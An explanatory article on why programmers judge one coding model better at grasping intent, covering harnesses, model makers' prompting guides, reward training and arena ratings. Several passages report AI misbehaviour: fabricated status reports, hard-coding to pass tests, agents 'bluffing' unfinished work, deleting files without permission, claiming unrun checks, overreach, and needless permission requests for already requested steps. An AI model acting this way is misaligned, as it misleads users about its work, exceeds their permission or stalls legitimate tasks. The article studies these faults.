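# Why users find one coding model better than another at understanding intent

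## What coding assistants are and what understanding intent means

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes and changes software in response to requests in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. Programmers who use several assistants often say that one of them "gets what I mean" better than another, even when the two score about the same on published tests. This claim is hard to assess, partly because it can mean several things and partly because programmers never use the model by itself.

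Misreading a request can do more damage now that coding assistants do more on their own. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the assistants of 2021 as autocomplete that suggested a line or a small block of code, which the developer looked at before accepting. The developer could dismiss a wrong guess with a keystroke. Current assistants are mostly coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands over many steps before the developer looks at anything, so a wrong guess at the first step can spread through a dozen files.

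### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a test. Software called a harness does these things for it, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires a loop, tools, management of what the model sees, and controls on what the model may do. This excludes simple code completion, which keeps no record of a task.

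A harness can be small. *Harness Engineering* (2026) sketches one in about 90 lines of Python, with one tool for running shell commands and three for reading, writing and editing files. Commercial harnesses are much larger and change often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update to the harness can alter which tools are available or when the loop stops while the model stays the same.

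The distinction matters when someone compares two products. In April 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) began letting customers choose a model inside the Claude and Codex agents on its site, but the Claude agent offered only Anthropic's models and the Codex agent only OpenAI's. Someone who switches between these agents therefore changes both the model and the harness. GitHub's own product, Copilot, allows a cleaner comparison because it offers models from several companies. GitHub listed Anthropic and Google models for it in September, and also announced the addition of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even in Copilot, changing the model may change other things, because a harness may give different models different instructions, as Codex does.

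### How a request reaches the model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes what happens when a user types a request into Codex. The harness starts with standing instructions for the chosen model and a list of the tools it may call. It then adds a description of the permissions in force, any extra instructions from the user's settings, instructions gathered from files, and a note of the current folder. The user's message comes last. Each item in the input has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The name "system prompt" usually refers to the standing instructions at the top, which users of commercial products seldom see.

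The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the turn. It usually reports finished work, though Bolin notes that it can also be a follow-up question. When it is a question, all work stops until the user answers.

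The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild and resend the relevant history with each request (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*). When the history grows too long, harnesses commonly replace it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. If the summary omits a user's instruction "don't touch the billing code" and the model then changes that code, the user will probably blame the model.

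Very little of what the model reads comes from the user's message. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a sample session with representative sizes in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The user asks for a fix to a login bug in 45 tokens. By then the harness has already loaded about 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the system prompt and 1,800 for a project file called CLAUDE.md. The agent then reads four source files, adding another 6,900. The request is therefore about 0.3 per cent of what the model in this example has read before it proposes a change.

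Users can mistake the effect of a project file for the model's insight. Teams use the file to record conventions and prohibitions, such as "do not edit generated/", an example from Anthropic's *Give Claude context*. If the agent follows a convention that the user never mentioned, a colleague may have written it in the file months earlier. The model isn't guaranteed to follow the file, though. Claude Code delivers it as a message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes such files as context, "not enforced configuration".

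Settings can also make the same model seem cautious on one machine and headstrong on another. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In its automatic mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking. Whoever writes the harness can add instructions that make the model seem to have better judgement. Valente noticed that the model in Ark sometimes changed files it had never read, and added a line to the system prompt telling it to read every file before changing it.

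### Instruction and intent

An instruction is what the user explicitly asks for, while intent is what the user wants done, whether or not the instruction covers it. Lahiri illustrates the difference with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs satisfy the instruction, and only the user can say which one is right.

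A request like this is underspecified because it leaves open a choice that matters to the result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) adds that a request is underspecified only if the request and the available context together fail to settle what the user wants done. The same words can therefore be vague in one project and clear in another. If every other function in the codebase keeps one copy of a repeated item, "remove duplicates" may need no further explanation.

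Sometimes a user has no settled intent for the assistant to recover. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes a speaker who knows what they want but words it ambiguously from one who has not yet decided. Its example of the second is a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" an account, rejects the resulting analysis, and cannot say what would have been better. Wording the request differently would not have helped, and the manager might not have been able to give a useful answer to an early question.

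Users can also be clear about what they want but mistaken about what the job needs. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a module that retries payments after a timeout. The request logs show that the first payment has usually gone through, so doing exactly as asked would charge customers twice. The paper therefore distinguishes between stated requirements (what the user wrote), inferred requirements (what the agent concludes is needed) and true requirements (what the task needs).

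Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, turn the match between user and agent into a formula. A user $H$ writes an instruction $q_H$. The agent $C$ interprets it in an environment $\mathcal{T}$, which includes the context of the task, and arrives at a specification of the job:

$$z_C = \text{interpret}_C(q_H \mid \mathcal{T})$$

The user has an intended specification too, $z_H$. Task alignment is the comparison of the two:

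$$G(H, C; q_H) = \text{sim}(z_H, z_C)$$

This function measures similarity, so a higher value means a closer match, although Wang and colleagues call it the distance between the specifications. They suggest that human annotators could write down $z_H$ and a program could then compare the texts by shared words or by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between lists of numbers representing the texts.

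This definition is clear but hard to turn into a measurement. Researchers cannot inspect $z_C$ directly, so they have to reconstruct it from what the agent writes or does. The undecided manager has no stable $z_H$. Word overlap treats all parts of a specification alike, so two descriptions could agree almost completely and still differ on the one point the user cares about. Because $C$ is the whole agent, a low score alone cannot show whether the model misread the request or the harness left out something the model needed. Wang and colleagues' definition in words is also broader than their formula. It includes clarifying, surfacing assumptions and revising them as the work goes on, which a comparison at a single moment does not capture.

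### One request, four responses

Suppose a developer working on a web application that small firms use for invoicing types "the export button is slow, fix it". Four models given this request respond in four different ways, and each response could be the right one.

| Response | Unstated wish that would make it right | Facts in the project that would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the database query | Customers should get the file sooner, with as little change to the code as possible | There is one export button, and timing logs show the query taking 11 of the 12 seconds |
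| Asks which export the user means | The user has one page in mind and does not want the other disturbed | Two pages have slow export buttons, and no ticket or recent edit points to either |
| Rewrites the export module | The user is tired of repairs and wants the problem gone for good | Three earlier patches failed, and the project file marks the module for replacement |
| Only adds a loading indicator | Customers should stop thinking the button is broken and pressing it again | The delay comes from an outside tax service that the team cannot speed up |

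Small changes to the project would reverse these judgments. If the logs show that the 11 seconds are spent uploading the finished file, a faster query achieves almost nothing. If only one page has an export button, a minute's reading would have made the question unnecessary, and a developer who went to lunch after typing the request comes back to find no work done. The rewrite is a much worse choice in the week of a release, when a colleague is halfway through editing the same module. If customers need the file faster, adding a loading indicator comes close to avoiding the problem.

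An agent has to handle the two right-hand columns differently. It can discover the facts by reading files, running the export and timing it. Unless somebody has written the developer's wishes into the project, the agent must ask about them or guess. If it guesses, it can say so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which concerns research agents rather than coding agents, sorts responses to vague queries into three groups: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. In the export case, an agent taking the second approach would repair the invoice export and mention in its final message that the reports page has a similar button, which it left alone.

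### The abilities behind the word "understanding"

A developer who gets the right response from the table will probably say the model "understood". That word can cover at least five abilities, and a model could be strong in one and weak in another.

A developer who says a model understands intent may mean that it infers unstated needs. In the example, such a model would connect "slow" to the query, or to the customers who press the button twice. The opposite is literal execution, in which the model treats the instruction as the complete specification.

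Obeying stated limits calls on different strengths from guessing what the developer wants, because the model has to keep following a rule through many steps and a lot of other text. If the developer had added "no new dependencies", or the project file had contained that line, a fast export that relied on a new library would have been a failure, however well the model had diagnosed the delay.

To ask at the right time, a model has to distinguish what it can find in the project from what only the user can tell it. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which a model builds on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains further, and a new misunderstanding follows. One early question can prevent this, but a model that asked about everything would be just as tiresome and would hand back the work the developer wanted to delegate.

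Staying in scope means doing the job without taking on neighbouring work. The opposite is overreach, such as rewriting the export module when nothing in the request or the project supports it. Staying in scope can conflict with inferring unstated needs, because a model that readily goes beyond the words of a request will sometimes go too far. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which introduces a test based on vague instructions for running live systems, therefore scores acting on the wrong target separately from doing more than the request allowed. It also distinguishes clarifying questions from refusals, postponements and empty replies, although all four leave the system unchanged.

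The last ability is reporting clearly and truthfully on the finished work. If the model had only added an indicator, "The export is now fast" would be false. "The export still takes 12 seconds because of the tax service, so I added an indicator" would be accurate and would let the developer decide whether that is good enough. People who accept code with little or no review, a habit Lahiri discusses as "vibe coding", may have to judge the work mostly by the report.

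A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which for coding usually means running tests on the finished code. The score may not reflect these five abilities, because code can pass every test even if the model guessed when it should have asked, changed files nobody mentioned or misdescribed its own work.

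## What model makers say about how their models read instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two kinds of document about how their models treat a request: statements of how the company wants its models to behave, and prompting guides. The guides tell developers how a particular model tends to behave and what to change in their instructions when they move to it. They are the more useful evidence here, because a company has little reason to invent a behavior that its customers then have to work around.

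### The published norms

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks system instructions above developer instructions, and developer instructions above user instructions, as Codex does. It adds a level above these for rules that nobody can override, and a level below them for guidelines, which are defaults that context is enough to override. Under the spec, a model should follow every instruction that does not conflict with a higher or later one, and should respect both "explicit wording and underlying intent".

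Intent matters in this scheme in at least two ways. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. A model should also typically ignore an instruction that seems mistaken. That might include the request Liu and colleagues describe, where retrying a payment would charge customers twice.

OpenAI treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. Its example is an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025. Under one, the assistant is like a consultant with an agreed scope of work, limited to the actions, subgoals and costs that the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted.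 Under the other, the model should prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. Implicit acceptance is open to dispute, since a developer who types "the export button is slow, fix it" may or may not have agreed to a new export module.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. When Anthropic introduced the document, it argued that a model needs to know why its makers want a behaviour in order to apply broad principles to situations that rules don't cover. The company keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters and acknowledges that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test.

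OpenAI puts more weight on whose instruction prevails, while Anthropic puts more on the model's judgement. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. For ordinary coding requests, though, the two companies' documents give much the same advice: work out what the user means beyond the literal words, without taking over the task. The documents therefore do little to explain why a programmer would find one company's model better at understanding intent than the other's.

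These norms also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not always meet them. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, yet three months after publishing it, the company released a model and warned customers about how literally the model interprets instructions.

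### What the prompting guides report

That model was Claude Opus 4.7, but companies had made similar claims about earlier models. In May 2025 OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o at precise instruction following. In its guide to the Claude 4 models, written the same year, Anthropic said it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely than their predecessors. It added that customers who had liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models might now have to request it.

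Not all later Claude models continued in that direction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by adding extra files, needless abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that the model took instructions literally, whereas earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, and it told users to adjust their prompts and harnesses.

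Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes literal execution most plainly. The model "does not infer requests you didn't make", and it does not silently extend an instruction from one item to the next. In the invoicing application, a developer who asks for a new date format in the invoice export should expect the change only there, even if the reports page needs it too. Anthropic advises stating the scope, for instance by writing that a change applies to every section, not just the first. The model is most literal at low settings of "effort", which controls how much it reasons. Anthropic presents this literalness as an advantage for carefully tuned prompts and automated pipelines, where predictable behaviour matters most.

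Several later models tend to take more initiative again, though Anthropic also lists literal instruction following as a trait of Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model may add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be, but also that it may take "only report high-severity issues" literally. The model can have both habits because a reporting limit is written in the prompt, while users rarely write down where a job ends.

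Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model occasionally does things nobody wanted, such as drafting an email. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes both overreach and excessive caution in that model. When asked to build an open-ended feature, Fable 5.1 may repair nearby code or commit more test files than the change warrants. On long tasks, it sometimes stops to ask "Shall I apply this?" about a step the user has already requested. Anthropic still tells developers to look at approvals, among other things, in Fable 5.2.

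OpenAI's models have changed direction too. In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 as "delivering what you asked for with less back and forth". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. OpenAI says it designed Astra to collaborate more effectively by asking when the answer could materially change the result. It concedes that the model can therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

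Astra is also more sensitive to instructions in project files such as AGENTS.md and in "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions. An unclear line in one of them can make the model stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files. If a user has forgotten the line, the model will seem to misunderstand a simple request.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer paragraphs to add to the prompt. Anthropic notes that Claude, when asked "can you suggest some changes", will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made. It offers two alternative paragraphs, one that makes Claude act by default and one that makes it hold back until the user clearly asks for a change. OpenAI supplies a system prompt paragraph that tells Astra to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and similar phrases as instructions to do the work.

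Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, to stop it from asking for permission needlessly. The company adds that this instruction can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

Anthropic's advice isn't entirely consistent either. Willison (2026) hosted a discussion with two members of the Claude Code team and reports their tip that users should let Fable decide when to write tests. The later guide to Fable 5.1 gives developers a detailed rule about which tests to commit. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, also from Anthropic, says that examples of tool use constrain the newest models, while the general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format and tone. The two statements concern different uses of examples, but a developer could easily miss that.

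Anthropic reports that Fable 5 tends to do better when users explain why they want something. Without an explanation the model has to guess, and *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it doing so whenever the prompt leaves something unknown. For the slow export button, adding "customers press it twice because nothing seems to happen" would give the model a reason to include a loading indicator, which was missing from the original request.

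These guides compare each model only with earlier models from the same company. Readers can learn that Astra asks more questions than GPT-5.6 Sol did and that Opus 4.7 is more literal than Opus 4.6, but not whether Astra asks more often than Fable 5.2. The guides also show that the behavior of a company's models can change within months, which is a reason to distrust general claims that "Claude" or "GPT" understands intent better.

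### A prompt that fails when the model takes it literally

Suppose a team has an agent that reviews proposed code changes, with this instruction:

> Review this change for bugs. Only report high-severity issues and don't nitpick.

A change contains ten real bugs, three of them serious. The team's old model finds eight, including the serious ones, and reports them all because it reads the second sentence as a mild request for tact. The new model finds nine but reports only three, because it judges that the other six fall below the bar.

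The team measures recall, the share of real bugs that appear in the report, and sees it drop from 80 to 30 per cent. The new model looks worse even though it found more bugs. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.8 describes the pattern. The model may investigate as thoroughly as its predecessor and identify the bugs, but then leave out those below the stated bar. Precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, typically rises.

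Anthropic's preferred repair separates finding from filtering. Adapted to this case, it might read:

> Review this change for bugs. Report everything you find, including minor or uncertain problems. Give each one a severity and confidence level so we can filter the list afterwards.

The new model would now report all nine bugs, probably with some false alarms. If the team wants a short list straight away, Anthropic suggests replacing "high-severity" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

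It isn't clear which model understood the team better. The old one ignored part of the prompt, and the team happened to like the result. If a release had been due that evening and they had wanted only the serious bugs, the same behavior would have been a nuisance.

The example also shows a bias in everyday comparisons. People adjust their prompts, often without noticing, until the model they use does what they want. When they try the same prompts on another model, the familiar one has an advantage unrelated to how well either infers intent.

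### What the makers measure

Makers publish some measurements of these habits, but their prompting guides tend to give the direction of a result without its size. Anthropic tested instructing Fable 5.1 to report neighbouring problems instead of fixing them, and to keep its tests in proportion. Unrequested additions and committed test code fell "substantially", with "no measurable change in task success". If that holds up, the extra work did not measurably improve task success as Anthropic defined it, although users might still have valued some of it. The guide does not give the number of tasks or the size of the fall.

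Anthropic also told Fable 5 to check each statement about its progress against tool output before making it. In the company's tests, this instruction "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. This implies that the model fabricated reports on some of those tasks without the instruction, but the guide does not state how often.

Broader safety scores are harder to apply to coding. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 had substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.7, but that category includes both deception and cooperation with misuse. If the model cooperated with misuse less often, its overall score would improve even if it described its own code no more accurately.

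In the system card for Opus 4.8, the testing report released with the model, Anthropic describes five cases in which the model fell short of human researchers. It labels three as ignoring a correction, two as fabrication and two as skipping an easy check, with some cases given two labels. It labels the remaining case a failure to follow instructions. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes most of these failures as apparent lying, laziness or carelessness.

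The labels do not establish why a model failed. A model might ignore a correction because it gives the user's words too little weight, or because the correction was lost when the conversation was summarised. Anthropic also chose the five cases as illustrations, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Still, failures like these would make a user feel misunderstood.

In June 2025, OpenAI reported that expert reviewers consistently rated its o3-pro model above o3 for instruction following, clarity and accuracy. Reviewers can check whether an answer obeys the limits in a prompt, but they have to guess at the intent behind it unless they wrote the prompt themselves. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a newer suite that tests how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A high score would mean that a model behaves as OpenAI intends, which may not be what users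 want.

### How training could produce the differences

After a model has learned from large amounts of text and code, its makers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring method rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Models of equal ability can develop different habits if their makers reward different things.

The simplest reward for training a coding model is 1 if the finished code passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. A two-line fix and a sprawling rewrite earn the same reward if both pass, so the reward does not discourage making unnecessary changes. If nobody is available to answer questions during training, a model that stops to ask one earns 0, so training favours guessing. The reward can also favour code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes focuses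 too much on making tests pass. It provides a prompt to discourage hard-coded values, but does not attribute the habit to any particular reward.

Human preference works differently. People compare two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, $r$. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

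If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer with unrequested extras, the formula scores that answer about 0.4 higher. The advantage is small, but training on many thousands of such examples can teach the model to add extras routinely. Much depends on who does the rating. A thorough rewrite may impress a stranger even though the person who made the request and has to maintain the code would reject it.

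Makers can also reward the conduct of an agent over a whole session, including when it asks. Suppose a job done as the user wanted is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. The model has a probability $p$ of guessing the user's wish correctly. If it asks first, the probability rises to $q$, but the interruption costs $c$. Asking then pays when

$$q - c > p$$

If $q$ is 0.95, $p$ is 0.7 and an interruption subtracts 0.05, asking is worth 0.90 and the model should ask. If an interruption subtracts 0.40, asking is worth only 0.55 and the model should go ahead. Two models could be equally good at judging how unclear a request is, but one would seem inquisitive and the other decisive if they weighed interruptions differently. Users who dislike interruptions would probably say that the decisive model understood them better, at least until it guessed wrong.

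It is unclear how much this explains the habits of real models, because makers disclose their aims more readily than their rewards. Anthropic says it trained the Claude 4 models for precise instruction following, and OpenAI connects Astra's questions to a design goal. Neither statement specifies the reward or its weight. Outsiders are inferring when they say that tests taught Claude to hard-code values, or that OpenAI penalized interruptions only lightly when it trained Astra. The maker's choice of training examples could have similar effects, as could the standing instructions in a harness.

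One of Anthropic's remedies, a paragraph added to the prompt, removed much of Fable 5.1's unrequested work. The model must therefore already have been able to keep to a narrower reading of the task, and its habit of doing more was a default from training that users could change.

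## Blind comparisons and preference votes

Several websites show people answers from rival companies' models side by side and ask them to choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes when *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used its ratings.

### From votes to ratings

In a pairwise comparison, a person types a request, and the site sends it to two models and shows both answers together without the models' names. The person votes for the better answer, and in Arena's Battle Mode learns afterwards which models wrote the two answers. Programmers who run informal side-by-side tests usually know which model is which, and their opinion of the company can influence their judgement. Hiding the names removes most of that effect.

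Voters know what they meant by the request because they wrote it, but their votes don't record why they preferred an answer. A voter may prefer an answer because it met an unstated wish, because the code ran without errors, or because they liked the color of the buttons.

A program turns the votes into ratings, usually with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

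where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings. This is the formula that reward models use for human preference, on a different scale. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, and leaderboards often call the result an Elo rating, after the chess system.

If model A leads model B by 50 points, the formula predicts that A wins about 57 per cent of votes, since $1/(1 + 10^{-50/400}) \approx 0.571$. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 per cent.

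The program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. This lets it compare models that voters never saw side by side. If A is 50 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A would beat C in 70 per cent of votes. The prediction assumes that one number per model is enough. That assumption fails if A is better at web pages and C at database work.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. If one model truly wins 57 per cent of direct votes against another, about 190 votes are enough to distinguish that from an even split at the usual 95 per cent level. A five-point rating lead means winning 50.7 per cent of votes, and confirming it takes more than 18,000 votes.

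A rating also doesn't show how opinion divides. The same 50-point lead could mean that every user prefers A 57 per cent of the time, or that 57 per cent of users always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In the second case, a programmer should care much more about which group they belong to.

### Copilot Arena and votes inside the editor

People who visit a voting site often make up a request for the occasion. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected votes from developers at work, through a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension showed two completions, one above the other. Developers pressed Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, and their choice counted as a vote. Those who liked neither kept typing.

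The extension showed the completions in random order and waited until both were ready, so that a faster model would not win by appearing first. Over three months it served more than 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models and gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. That is about one vote for every 390 suggestions, so the ranking is based on the small minority of cases in which a developer accepted one.

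DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, with Codestral close behind. This ranking differed from most others available at the time. Chi and colleagues compared it with five others using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and about 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.62 for coding votes on Chatbot Arena (Arena's original chat site), 0.48 for that site's general votes, and between -0.15 and 0.10 for three static benchmarks. Coefficients based on ten models or fewer are rough, and even 0.62 could be partly luck. Still, the benchmark scores barely predicted which completions developers would accept.

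Chi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the mix of tasks. Contest-style algorithm problems, which many benchmarks consist of, made up only 18 per cent of their data. When they compared votes on front-end and back-end work with votes on algorithm design, 31 per cent of the possible win-rate changes between models were larger than about 17 percentage points. That share was 18 per cent when they split the data by context length, and under 7 per cent when they split it into Python and everything else. Each pair of models had only about 260 votes on average before any splitting, so chance probably explains some of the changes, but the contrast between task and language is large enough to take seriously. Programmers who build user interfaces and programmers who write algorithms could both be right to prefer different models.

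The longer a pair of completions took to appear, the less likely users were to vote by accepting one. Chi and colleagues therefore chose fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Because both completions appeared together, the experiment could not show how much slowness counts against a model when a developer uses it alone. In an ordinary editor, even a completion that fits well is useless if it arrives after the developer has typed the line.

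The study also shows how much the surrounding software can change a model's apparent ability. Most chat models were poor at filling a gap in the middle of existing code, mainly because they repeated lines or got the format wrong. Chi and colleagues told the models to start by repeating some of the code before the gap and to end with some of the code after it, then removed the duplicates. With no change to the models themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on a standard test rose from 56.1 to 73.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4 to 49 per cent.

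Copilot Arena tested one kind of intent fairly directly. The developer wrote no instruction, so the model had to infer what came next from the code around the cursor. But each guess covered only a few lines, and the median user took seven seconds to vote. An agent that spends an hour editing a dozen files has many more chances to misread its user.

### Current arenas for web applications

Code Arena, Arena's current site for coding comparisons, opened in November 2025 and replaced WebDev Arena. According to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation*, the models create, edit and run files through tool calls, and people compare the results on functionality, usability and fidelity to the request. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* says models win by making an appealing application that "functions as the user intended it to". By 19 June 2026, Code Arena's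 leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Arena's rankings every week. These are selected web development entries for 16 to 22 November 2026, from its *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The last column applies the rating formula. The words in brackets are the models' reasoning settings.

| Model | Rating and margin | Votes | Predicted share of votes for Fable 5.2 against it |
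|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1824 ± 16 | 2,042 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1819 ± 11 | 4,952 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xHigh) | 1772 ± 9 | 6,785 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1769 ± 15 | 2,093 | 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1766 ± 15 | 1,913 | 58% |
| Qwen4 Max (xHigh) | 1751 ± 16 | 1,797 | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1683 ± 9 | 6,022 | 69% |

Anthropic's two leading models are tied within the margin of error, and both are clearly ahead of Google's and OpenAI's best. These results are fairly good evidence that people who ask two unnamed models for a web page tend to prefer Claude's. They are weaker evidence about any single request, since voters would choose Astra's page over Fable 5.2's about 42 per cent of the time.

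The ranking changes with the kind of work. On Arena's general text board for the same week, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 and Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1503. IT之家 warns against comparing scores across boards and notes that the scores reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability.

Ratings can miss differences in how literally models take instructions. At the start of September, IT之家 reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 shared first place on the coding board with 1552 points each, one point ahead of Fable 5. Anthropic told users to adjust their prompts for Opus 4.7 because it takes instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, yet voters rated the two equally. Perhaps some voters liked the literal model and about as many liked the looser one. Short requests may also seldom bring out the difference.

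### What a quick vote leaves out

In the earlier example of the developer with the slow export button, two models might each return a working page on which the export takes one second. One has changed a single database query, while the other has rewritten the export module, added a library and changed how tax amounts are rounded. A voter who clicks the button sees no difference, and the vote is counted long before the accountant finds the rounding error at the end of the quarter.

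Web votes are especially prone to this problem because voters judge a page, which may look finished when the code behind it is not. *Web design* (Rozier, 2026) lists 23 boards from Design Arena, a similar site where internet users blindly judge websites, games, mobile apps and 3D work. These boards help people choose a model for visual design. They are much less useful for judging whether a model respected a project file or left the billing code alone, since a new page made for an arena usually has neither.

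For longer work, Arena has largely abandoned pairwise votes. In its Agent Arena, a user works with a single agent, and the site assigns the main model at random. The model's name stays hidden even after the user gives feedback. Since random assignment should spread easy and hard requests evenly among the models, Arena can estimate a model's effect by subtraction:

$$\text{effect of } m = E[Y \mid \text{model } m] - E[Y \mid \text{a random model}]$$

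Here $E$ means the average and $Y$ is the outcome of a session. Arena calculates this separately for each kind of outcome and averages the results into a figure it calls net improvement. Arena currently varies only the main model and keeps the rest of the agent the same, so differences come from how the model behaves in Arena's harness.

Arena launched the board with five outcomes. One is whether the user marks the task as a success, and another is whether praise outnumbers complaints (such as "you misunderstood entirely"). A third, steerability, is whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting the agent. The two technical outcomes are how long the agent takes to recover from a failed command and whether it calls tools that don't exist. Arena has since revised the index to use four signals.

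Steerability is a closer measure of understanding intent than a vote is, but it can be measured only after something has gone wrong. A model that interprets most requests correctly will receive few corrections, and those may concern the hardest misunderstandings. It could then score worse than a careless model whose many errors are easy to correct. Random assignment balances the requests each model receives but not the corrections, which depend on the errors each model makes.

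In the November week that IT之家 covered, Fable 5.2 led the agent board with a net improvement of 27.44 per cent, plus or minus 3 points. Opus 5.5 followed with 19.12 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra came seventh with 13.91 per cent. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were nearly tied in votes on finished web pages, so agent sessions seem to show a difference between them that those votes don't. Not all of these sessions involve programming. In one week's sample of 160,480 tasks, Arena classified 17.5 per cent as writing code and 8.9 per cent as debugging it.

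Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks agents on coding work. On 22 November, Fable 5.2 was again first, 107 points ahead of the next entry. The board covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. The agent boards aren't based on head-to-head votes, so the earlier formula for converting a lead into a win rate doesn't apply here.

Arena's observations also suggest why a comparison should not end at the first answer. Most users start by delegating a whole task, then take back control after they see what the agent has done. Agents usually address every part of a multi-part request. When they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, they present unfinished work as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who votes within seven seconds would probably not notice the bluff, so the confident report would help the model in that vote, though it would hurt the model later if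 the user found out.

Arena now ranks models separately on some of these faults. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only tenth for web development in November, 81 points behind the leader. It looks mediocre to a programmer who cares most about web pages, but someone tired of agents that exceed their permission might rank it near the top.

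### Style, length and tone

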